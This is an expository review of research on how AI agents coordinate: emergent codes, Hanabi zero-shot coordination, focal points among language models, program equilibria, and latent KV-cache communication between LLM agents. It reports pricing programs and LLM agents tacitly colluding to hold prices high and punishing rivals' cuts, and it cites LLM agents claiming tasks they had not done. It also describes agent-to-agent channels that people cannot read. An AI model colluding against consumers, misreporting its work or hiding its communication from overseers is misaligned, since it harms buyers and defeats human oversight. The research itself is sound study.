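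Two agents that trained together succeeded in 98.7% of episodes with scores they had not seen in training. The researchers then paired each agent with an exact copy of itself:

| Training | Success with another agent from the group | Success with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, always with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, sometimes with copies of themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% |
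| Three agents, always with each other | 97.7% | 94.4% |

The first pair had developed two codes, one for each direction, and neither agent had needed to understand its own. Adding a third agent made the codes more alike, because each agent now had to understand two partners and be understood by both, which is easier if everyone uses similar signals. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also arranged 15 agents in a ring, in which each trained only with its two neighbours and with itself. Agents further apart used less similar codes and succeeded less often, much as people can find distant dialects harder to understand than neighbouring ones.

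To test whether the messages mattered, the researchers looked at episodes in which both items had high scores, so that neither agent could guess the answer from the item it had seen. The agents with messages succeeded in 85% of these episodes. Agents trained without messages succeeded in 60% if they could see each other and 40% if they couldn't. All these agents had their own memory, so this control isolates the effect of messages better than the one with silent predators.

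In a second game, two items appeared at different times and the agents had to collect them in the order they appeared. They could exchange messages only when they stood next to each other, after the items had appeared. The researchers could infer from the messages, with better than chance accuracy, when and where an item had appeared. The messages therefore carried information about past events, one of the things agents must be able to describe according to the argument for language. But an item could appear at only six possible times, and training took about a billion steps of simulated play.

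### What the designers supplied

These agents coordinated without a natural language, using signals whose meanings nobody had given them. This refutes the claim that coordination is logically impossible without human language. It also shows more than the universality of logic gates does, because in these experiments a search actually found the codes.

In nearly every case, a designer chose a task in which signalling helped, provided a channel with a suitable number of symbols, and decided what counted as success. Some designers also gave partial credit, copied one strategy into every agent, or taught easy cases first. The results therefore don't show that machines left to themselves would develop the signals they need. Mordatch and Abbeel's pointing agents show that search can work without a dedicated channel, and Werner and Dyer's animals show that it can work without a score. But no experiment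 here removed all this help at once, or gave the agents a task as open as planning what to do about an unexpected window.

In the foraging game, the agents that couldn't understand their own copies needed only a third partner or some practice with themselves to fix this, not English. The remaining problem is how partners that have never practised together can coordinate.

### Partners that did not train together

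Researchers study this problem, which they call zero-shot coordination, with the card game Hanabi. Each player can see the other's cards but not their own. Players can give a limited number of hints, each pointing out all the cards of one colour or number in their partner's hand. Together they try to play the cards of five colours in order, for at most 25 points. Hints have a fixed literal meaning, but good players add other meanings by convention. For example, a hint about blue might also mean "play your newest card".

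Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents to play a card game using an existing method in which each agent practised only with its training partner. The agents scored 23.97 points with that partner and 2.52 with agents from separate training runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

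Their remedy, Other-Play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices. Suppose two strangers must each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary training settles on one of the nine, but separate runs settle on different ones, and strangers who choose among the nine at random match on average only once in nine attempts. Other-Play randomly relabels the nine identical levers for one partner during training, so the agent can't rely on any one of them and learns to pull the tenth.

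Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi by shuffling the colours in the same way. This raised the agents' score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the agents to predict which of their own cards they could play raised the score to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Twenty people from a board-game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary one.

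The method needs designers who know which features of a task are interchangeable. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* by rewarding agents for keeping their choices random during training. They proved that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough reward for randomness leads every run to the same policy, which treats interchangeable options alike. In Hanabi, agents trained this way played almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones. In Yokai, a cooperative game about grouping hidden cards by colour, enough randomness to make the runs agree also made the agents play very badly.

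Agents trained with the same program might coordinate more easily than agents trained with programs that different engineers wrote. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training Other-Play agents for Yokai with 11 variants of the software. Agents from different variants averaged 4.85 points together, and agents from the same variant averaged 4.89. However, the same team produced all 11 variants, and every agent used Other-Play.

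*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) instead described the game to its agents in text. They practised only with themselves, yet did about as well with separately trained copies. The agents never exchanged sentences, but the text may have helped by giving every training run the same starting point.

In the latest successor to this work, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the rules of a game and two hours to write, test and revise a program that would play well with unfamiliar partners. The finished program then played without the model. In some runs, the model also received an English description of conventions that human Hanabi players use. The table gives average scores with four kinds of partner, the last of which is a bot that volunteers programmed to follow those conventions.

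| Player | Its own training partner or copy | A separate run of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows the human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice with a training partner | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Practice with a high reward for randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
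| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, rules and conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by a program from GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

In the second row, agents that have not been paired before coordinate almost perfectly without language if they all learned by the same method, but they fail with a partner that follows conventions from outside that method. The English description raised the score of Claude Fable 5.1's programs with that partner from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the partner scores with a copy of itself. Programs by GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, improved from 7.42 to 18.54.

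Even without the description, the programs did much better with the bot than the other methods did. This may be because the models' training text covered Hanabi. When Chirra and colleagues questioned the models about the conventions, the models earned 83 to 89% of the available points. Prior exposure to the game explains less in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchen layouts, but its programs from separate runs worked together better than agents from separate runs of any earlier method. All the models were trained on human text, though, so their programs may work together partly because of assumptions learned from that text.

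In these games, the players got their shared conventions from language but did not use it to communicate, since they could only make moves and give the hints that the rules allow. The conventions could also have come from sources other than English. Other researchers had already programmed similar conventions by hand, and the bots in the fourth column had learned from more than 147,000 games that people had played. But the first method required an engineer to translate each convention into code, and the second required a large record of how the partners play, while the language models needed only a written description.

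## Coordination without any messages

When Mordatch and Abbeel disallowed messages, their agents pointed at landmarks and pushed their partners. Agents can coordinate even without pointing or pushing if something else aligns their choices, such as shared knowledge or an event they can both see.

### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random choices would match one time in 100, but many people choose 1, 50 or 100. Two people who chose at random among just those three would match one time in three.

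Such an option is called a focal point. The prize is the same for every number, so 50 can stand out only because of something outside the game, and each player has to expect it to stand out to the other. Focal points therefore depend on background the players share.

Aharon and colleagues gave language models 28 questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They told each model that it and another language model would score only if both chose the same option. The table shows the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice would give about 1.

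| Questions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

These scores compare each model with others in its family. When the researchers pooled several families, people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

One of those questions offered a choice of five times of the week. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two of the options. When the researchers told the models that they and their partners came from Nottingham, nearly all of them chose Saturday night, and a pair of answers matched about 95% of the time.

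Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People clearly favoured Florida. The models tended to take the first option on the list, but when the researchers advised picking the odd one out, the models mostly chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. With that advice, they matched one another about as often as people did. A person paired with one of these models would usually have failed to coordinate, because people and models had different focal points.

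More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option, which is useless if the partner's list is in a different order.

### Language models that try to choose alike

Language models share a lot of background. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, up to eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, so two answers drawn at random would match at least 90% of the time. Even "Pick a word" produced "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

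The models weren't trying to match anyone, so the census measures what they have in common before they reason about a partner. In the training pipelines that Parikh examined, models moved most towards the common answers when developers trained them on example responses. As with the Hanabi programs, such models may agree without messages because of the human text they learned from.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single-round games without messages, telling them only that the other players were running the same model. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, 0 the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, and −1 the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. Most of the smaller open-weight models made only partial gains. Only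 the open-weight models played in teams, and nearly all of their scores were below 0 when they had three actions to choose from.

One of the two-player games was the stag hunt, in which hunting a stag pays best if everyone joins in, while hunting a hare pays less but is safe. Two of the open-weight models scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in it without exchanging a word. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a four-player version with older models, which could send a one-word message in some of the games:

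| Players | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with a one-word message |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one model family | 52.2% | 100% |

A player used the word to tell the others what that player intended to do, which they could not see. A single bit could have conveyed the same information. The difference between the two rows suggests that a shared background can replace part, but not all, of the message.

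Messages were less useful when the players' interests conflicted. In a ten-round game where players contributed to a common fund, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but reduced the average payoff from 184 to 128, because other players exploited and punished agents that had signalled cooperation.

Some failures may be due to the models' age. Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by an earlier generation of models, including GPT-5.2, coordinated poorly with unfamiliar partners even in simplified tasks.

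### When agents must choose differently

Being alike is a disadvantage when two agents have to take different actions. In a game of this kind from Sinishaw and colleagues, several open-weight models scored below −0.5 because copies with the same information tended to make the same choice. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that in more complicated tasks, identical models acting at the same time failed to divide up contested targets and also failed to converge on shared ones.

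Suppose two identical robots must go through different doors, and each chooses the left door with probability p. They choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. But if they can see when they collide and try again, each tossing a coin every time, the chance that they are still stuck after ten attempts is 1 in 1,024.

*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) describes a larger system of this kind. Each copy of a language model saw only its own state and those of its neighbours, then chose a new state for itself. Asking for randomness in the prompt didn't make the answers vary as required, so the researchers gave the copies a die and let them decide when to roll it. In two runs with 81 copies, the number of conflicts fell to zero and the copies stopped rolling. They sent no messages, but they needed to see their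 neighbours' states and have many chances to change their own.

Sometimes the first collision does too much harm. Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same moment. In the table, the first number in each cell is the first car's payoff.

| | Second car goes | Second car stops |
|---|---|---|
| First car goes | −9, −9 | 1, 0 |
| First car stops | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Either car going while the other stops is an equilibrium, but the table doesn't determine which car should go. If both cars follow the same rule and randomise separately, the only equilibrium is for each to go one time in ten. Going then has an average payoff of 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0, the same as stopping. On average, the cars crash in one of every 100 meetings and both stop in 81.

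A traffic light does much better. It gives one driver green and the other red, with equal probability, so they never crash and each gets ½ on average. Neither has a reason to disobey. The driver with a green light knows the other will stop, so going earns 1 and stopping earns 0. The driver with a red light knows the other will go, so stopping earns 0 and going earns −9.

The economist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A device recommends a combination of actions a with probability q(a), and each player sees only their own part, aᵢ. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

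Σ q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions, uᵢ is player i's payoff, and the sum is over every possible a₋ᵢ. In the example, the sum is ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5 for a green light and ½ × (0 − (−9)) = 4.5 for a red one.

A traffic light can direct two cars without either car sending anything to the other. The cars could use synchronised clocks instead, with one going first in even minutes and the other in odd minutes. In both cases, they need a shared signal and compatible rules for responding to it. Somebody has to install those rules, or the cars have to learn them.

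### Marks in a shared workspace

Ants that find food leave a chemical trail on their way home, and other ants follow the trail and add to it. Suppose there are two routes to the food, one half as long as the other. Ants on the short route make twice as many trips in an hour, so its trail becomes stronger and attracts more ants, even if no ant compares the routes. Trails also evaporate, so routes to exhausted food gradually disappear. Biologists use the term stigmergy for coordination through changes to a shared environment.

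*Modelling of self-driven particles* describes an experiment with groups of 4 to 17 robots driving around a circle 52 centimetres across. A projector drew a trail behind each robot. The robots moved at 7 centimetres per second where the trail was strong and at 1.4 where it was weak, and any robot that caught up with the one ahead stopped for a second. In one run, six robots that had started evenly spaced formed a loose cluster. The groups behaved as a mathematical model of ant trails predicted, provided the trail faded slowly enough. But the robots had no task beyond driving in a circle, and the designers had chosen how the robots responded to the trail.

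An ant trail is arguably a message, since ants evolved to lay trails that other ants follow. But the same process works with unintended marks, such as a path that walkers wear into grass. The process requires a place that all the agents can change and sense, and marks that last long enough for others to find.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses these payoffs:

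| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once, the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit programs to play for them, where each program can read the other's code before choosing. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is called a program equilibrium.

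*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that programs can ignore the code they read, so two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium. Access to code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on the same kind of program.

Requiring an exact copy is also fragile, because a single extra space would make both programs defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more tolerant program, which cooperates if it can prove that its partner would cooperate with it. Such proofs are hard to use in practice, so the paper proposes having a language model read the partner's code and judge what it would do. In any version, each player must be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run.

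### Pricing algorithms

Competing firms can all earn more if none of them undercuts the others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would discover this without communicating. In their main simulation, two firms sold similar products and set prices simultaneously in each period. They chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the price that would maximise their combined profit.

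Each firm used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. The situation s was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After choosing price a, earning a profit and reaching a new situation s′, the program updated one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × the highest Q in s′]

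The learning rate α controls how quickly new results replace old estimates, and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. They had no prior information about the market and no instructions to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

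A gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means that the firms earn as much as if they set prices jointly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and experimentation settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the combination the researchers studied most closely, the gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices could just mean that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting pays. To check, the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. In the next period, the other program cut its own price by about 13%, whether the first cut had been large or small. If both had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the second program would drop to roughly 1.54, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47 and a production cost of 1. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program that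 cut first lost 3 to 4% of its long-run profit on average, and more than 95% of cuts were unprofitable. Programs that couldn't remember past prices had no way to punish a cut, and they priced close to the competitive level.

This is good evidence that trial and error can find a fairly elaborate form of coordination using prices as the only channel. But with mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. Such training would transfer only partly. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

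The market was also much simpler than real ones. The researchers made it more realistic in several ways, but only one at a time. The firms still colluded when their costs differed, when demand changed at random and when they had 100 prices to choose from. Collusion weakened most when an extra firm entered and left at random, which reduced the gain to less than 60% and made many price cuts profitable. Every firm also used the same kind of learning program, and the researchers acknowledge that coordination may be harder between different kinds.

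Language models could avoid the long training because they have already learned a good deal about pricing from human text. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine of them as pricing agents in simulated markets with two or three firms. Some kept prices above the competitive level, and one did so in both kinds of market. The objection about simplicity still applies because these markets were simulated, but the objection about training time is much weaker for language models.

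Without messages, language models don't always recover from a breakdown in cooperation as well as Calvano and colleagues' programs did. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes a pair that played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without messages. One player defected in round 6 to test the other. Each then copied the other's previous move, but out of step, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 they had settled into permanent defection. In a game with messages, both players defected in rounds 16 and 17, then used a message to return to cooperation together in round 18. These are only two games, but they show how a message can replace many rounds of trial and error.

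### What only one agent knows

Calvano and colleagues mention a harder problem that their simulations leave out. A firm whose costs fall has a good reason to lower its price, but its rival sees only the lower price and can't tell whether the firm is cheating. Similarly, a traffic light can't give an ambulance priority unless a siren, a sensor or something else identifies it.

Aharon and colleagues' search-and-rescue test shows how little shared background can help in such cases. For each of 65 real incidents in which hikers went missing, they gave a language model a map centred on the search's starting point and asked it to guess where the hiker was. They also tried four prompts that told the model to look for places that would stand out to a lost person. The best reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 incidents where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a prominent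 feature, such as a trail junction, the error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres.

About 30 bits are enough to specify a position to the nearest metre in an area 30 kilometres across. The searchers can only guess until a radio, a footprint or a helicopter sighting gives them some of that information.

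## Language models that exchange internal states instead of words

LLM agents usually share information by writing sentences to each other. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that human language suits machines badly. An LLM works internally with long lists of numbers, which it has to turn into words that its partner then turns back into numbers. Researchers have built systems that pass the numbers directly, an approach called latent communication.

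### What writing leaves out

Zhou and colleagues describe writing as a function that maps a model's internal states to texts. Many states lead to the same text, so a reader can't recover the writer's state. For example, a model that is 95% sure the left door is open and one that is 55% sure might both write "The left door is open". Zhou and colleagues argue that the resulting errors build up over many exchanges until the models no longer act together.

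Text certainly loses information in this way, but a receiver needs only enough to choose the right action. The difference between 95% and 55% confidence matters if the second robot could check the door first, and in that case the sender can write "I'm only 55% sure". Zhou and colleagues measure accumulated error by summing the squared differences between states at every step. That total grows with the length of the conversation even if the agents keep choosing the right actions. Writing also lets anyone check a message against the facts, and it can remove errors, because a small disturbance in the numbers disappears if the model still picks the same word.

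*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a review of 18 latent methods, compares the capacities of tokens and internal states. A token, which is a word or part of a word, carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the numbers behind it could in principle store more than 40,000. But a message can have many tokens, and capacity is only an upper limit on how much information is sent. A model computes its internal state from its weights and the text it has read and written, so an identical copy that reads all of that text can compute the same state. Latent communication between copies can therefore save computation, but it can't convey anything that the complete text would not. It is more useful when the alternative is a short summary, which may omit something important.

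Zhou and colleagues also object that LLMs learn to predict the next token of a text, which doesn't teach them to keep to a role or track how one agent's task depends on another's. They cite research in which LLM agents reported finishing tasks they had not carried out. This is a fair criticism of the training, but it would also apply to agents that exchanged internal states, because they would have had the same training. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask whether developers should train models for joint work from the start.

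### Hidden states and the KV cache

An LLM begins by looking up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts them to take account of the context. A layer's output for a token is that token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the latest token's hidden state h by a table, W_out, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

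probabilities for the next token = softmax(h W_out)

The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Context enters through a step called attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the results into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values:

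Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key. If one token scores 2 and two others score 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first token's value has the most influence.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the model stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. When it generates new text, everything it uses from the earlier text comes through this cache.

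A model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it writes them one at a time, which is much slower. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, timed two small models on multiple-choice questions:

| How the receiver answered | Time per question |
|---|---|
| Alone | 308 ms |
| After reading an analysis written by the sender | 1,596 ms |
| Using the sender's cache | 445 ms |

The sender took 1,312 ms to write its analysis, which was about 80 tokens long, and the receiver took 32 ms to read the analysis and the question.

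### Joining one agent's cache to another's

*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for one agent to continue from another agent's cache. For example, agent A might write a plan that agent B, running on the same model, has to carry out.

1. A reads a prompt of n_A tokens and produces m_A more. Its cache now covers T_A = n_A + m_A tokens.
2. B reads its own instructions, which are n_B tokens long, and stores their keys and values.
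3. In every layer ℓ, the system places A's keys after B's keys, and A's values after B's values:

K̃ᴮ,ℓ = [Kᴮ,ℓ ; Kᴬ,ℓ]  and  Ṽᴮ,ℓ = [Vᴮ,ℓ ; Vᴬ,ℓ]

4. The system renumbers the positions of A's tokens.
5. B starts writing, and its attention covers the whole joined cache.

The renumbering is necessary because these models record a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that depends on the position. A's tokens have positions 1 to T_A, which overlap with the positions of B's instructions. The system therefore gives the token at position t the rotation for position t + n_B:

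R(t)Kₜ → R(t + n_B)Kₜ

If B's instructions are 200 tokens long, A's first token moves from position 1 to position 201. When Jin and colleagues left out the position coding, the score of a system running on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 85.3% to 31.1% on a programming test.

The method assumes that A's cache affects what B writes in about the same way as A's text would:

p(y | A's cache, B's instructions) ≈ p(y | A's text, B's instructions)

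The two are not exactly equal, because A computed its keys and values without B's instructions in its context. If B had processed A's text itself, it would have computed them with those instructions already in context.

Jin and colleagues built three kinds of small team this way, pairing a solver with a critic, several solvers with a selector, and a planner with executors. For each question, GPT-5.2 chose which teams to combine, guided by a collection of 45 existing designs. With Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, these systems averaged 75.3% on eight benchmarks of mathematics, programming and question answering, compared with 66.1% for a team that exchanged text and 58.8% for a single agent. The cache-sharing systems used about a quarter as many tokens as the text team.

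Much of that improvement may come from GPT-5.2's choice of teams. Jin and colleagues isolated the channel by running each kind of team with text and with caches on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition:

| Team | Text | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Solvers and selector | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Planner and executors | 53.3% | 66.7% |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each gain is three or four problems. In another test, Jin and colleagues mixed sentences from unrelated problems into one model's working and passed it to a second model. With ten such sentences, the second model solved 47% of the problems when it got the working as text and 93% when it got the cache.

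These gaps are puzzling, because the method relies on a cache having about the same effect as the equivalent text. Some of the text teams may have passed on only part of their working, or their prompts may have suited the model less well. The results are good evidence that cache sharing works, but they don't show that the caches carried meaning that words could not.

### What other systems pass on

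| System | What the sender passes on | What makes it usable by the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | A weighted average of word embeddings | A shared table of embeddings |
| Interlat | Hidden states from the last layer | A trained adapter |
| ThoughtComm | Features extracted from hidden states | A trained encoder and decoder |
| Cache-to-Cache | A KV cache | A trained network that merges it with the receiver's cache |
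| LatentMAS | A KV cache that includes wordless reasoning | The same model on both sides |

CIPHER, the method closest to using words, sends an average of word embeddings weighted by the sender's probabilities. If the sender gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, it sends 0.6 times the embedding of "left" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "right". The message therefore includes the sender's uncertainty, which a single word would omit. Interlat sends a whole sequence of hidden states, which also reflect the surrounding context. In the version of Interlat that *LatCom* (2026) uses for comparison, every agent except the last sends compressed hidden states, and only the last writes an answer. ThoughtComm uses a trained encoder to extract features from several agents' hidden states and routes those features between agents.

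In Cache-to-Cache, both models read the same question. For each layer, a small network F takes the receiver's cache C and the sender's cache Cˢ, and adds a correction to the receiver's:

new cache = C + F(C, Cˢ)

A learned gate decides which layers receive a correction. Fu and colleagues trained F on 500,000 examples and left both language models unchanged. In tests on general knowledge, science and Chinese-language questions, the method scored about 3 to 5% higher on average than having the sender write an analysis, and it was 2.5 times as fast. But the teams that exchanged text were only prompted, so F's training may account for part of the gain.

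Fu and colleagues also tested whether the cache for a piece of text can hold information from earlier text. A model answered 58.4% of questions correctly without worked examples and 63.4% after reading some. When they let it read the examples but then deleted the examples' part of the cache, keeping only the question's part, it still scored 62.3%, so the stored numbers for the question held most of the benefit of the examples.

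LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removes words from the agents' own reasoning too. An agent normally picks a token and reads that token's embedding at the next step. In LatentMAS, it feeds its last hidden state h back in instead. Hidden states look statistically different from the embeddings that the first layer expects, so the system converts them:

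e = h Wₐ, where Wₐ ≈ W_out⁺ W_in

W_in is the table of token embeddings, and W_out⁺ reverses W_out as closely as possible. A planner, a critic and a refiner each take up to 80 of these wordless steps and pass on their caches, and then a solver writes the answer.

Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS improves accuracy by up to 14.6%, uses at least 70% fewer output tokens than text teams, and runs about four times as fast. The typical accuracy gain over sequential text teams is only 2.8% across nine benchmarks. On a set of easy science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 98.8% with LatentMAS, using 490 tokens, and 99.1% with text, using 2,085. These token counts exclude the wordless steps, which also take computation, so time is a fairer measure of the savings.

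### Whether the receiver uses the message

A team's score can improve even if the receiver learns nothing from the sender. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver in LatentMAS a cache from the wrong question. In one task, only the sender saw a list pairing four made-up names with four made-up words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. In other tasks, the receiver could see the whole question. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, including its accuracy on medical exam questions.

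| Cache the receiver got | Private list | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|
| From the right example | 100% | 75.2% |
| From another example | 11% | 74.8% |
| All zeros | 2% | about 60% |

The private-list test is strong evidence that a cache can carry facts. With the wrong cache, the receiver did worse than the 25% expected by chance, because it often answered from the wrong list. On the medical questions, the wrong cache worked almost as well as the right one, although an empty cache lowered the score by about 15 points. The receiver seems to have benefited from a normal cache, whatever question it came from. On school mathematics problems, the receiver scored 93.7% with either the right or the wrong cache. In all seven such tests with Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues could rule out a benefit from the right cache as large as the 2.8-point average gain that Zou and colleagues reported.

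This fits the theory of Pynadath and Tambe, in which messages have no value when every agent already sees everything relevant. Text would also have been enough to convey the private list. When Cheng and colleagues put the list in the receiver's prompt as a check on the task, Qwen3-8B again got every answer right.

Other systems did worse on the private list. With Cache-to-Cache's released network, the receiver answered about 23% correctly whether it got the right cache or the wrong one, so Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the sender's facts. KVComm, which passes on only some of the layers, reached 32% with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one. Cheng and colleagues tested one released version of each system, and a retrained version might do better. Still, Cache-to-Cache's benchmark gains don't establish that it can give the receiver new information.

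A sender also adds computation, which alone could improve the answer. To control for this, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, had the receiver generate a latent message for itself with the same amount of computation. The table gives differences in accuracy, in percentage points, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH-500).

| Comparison | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500, Qwen3-8B |
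|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's message against no message | −1.0 | +15.0 | +10.0 |
| Message about another problem against no message | −6.2 | +8.3 | +8.1 |
| Sender's message against the receiver's own | −2.0 | +6.7 | +10.0 |

In the middle column, more than half of the 15-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem. With equal computation, the sender had no clear advantage on GSM8K. Its only clear advantage was with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where the test used just 40 problems and the uncertainty ranged from 2.5 to 20 points. That result is also odd, because a message about the wrong problem helped the receiver more than the receiver's own message about the right one.

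Sometimes there is no need for a team at all. Liao, Smieszek and Ge (2026), in *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with text and latent teams on six benchmarks, using 100 questions from each. With Qwen3.5-9B, the results were:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Text team | Latent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science | 100% | 98% | 99% |
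| Harder science | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| School mathematics | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Medical exam | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| Basic programming | 85% | 79% | 76% |
| Function writing | 83% | 93% | 90% |

The latent and text teams both averaged 90.5%, and the single agent averaged 91.2%. On the science and mathematics questions, the latent team was about twice as fast as the text team, but the single agent was faster still. In tasks like these, latent communication mostly saves time for a team when a single agent would be enough.

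### Sending less

If text is harmful because it discards information, then passing on more of the internal state should help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, found the opposite when they passed on the cache of only one layer. They chose the layer by running the receiver with the full cache and then with each layer's cache alone, while feeding it the same tokens. For each layer l, they measured how far the receiver's final hidden states moved:

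D_l = (1/Td) Σₜ ‖hₜ(full) − hₜ(l)‖²

T is the number of tokens and d is the length of a hidden state. The layer with the smallest D_l became the channel for every later task, which reduced the data sent by a factor of 28 to 36 compared with LatentMAS. Accuracy was up to 23.3 points higher than with the better of two earlier latent methods, and comparable to that of teams that communicate in text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the single layer may filter out distracting information, as text also can.

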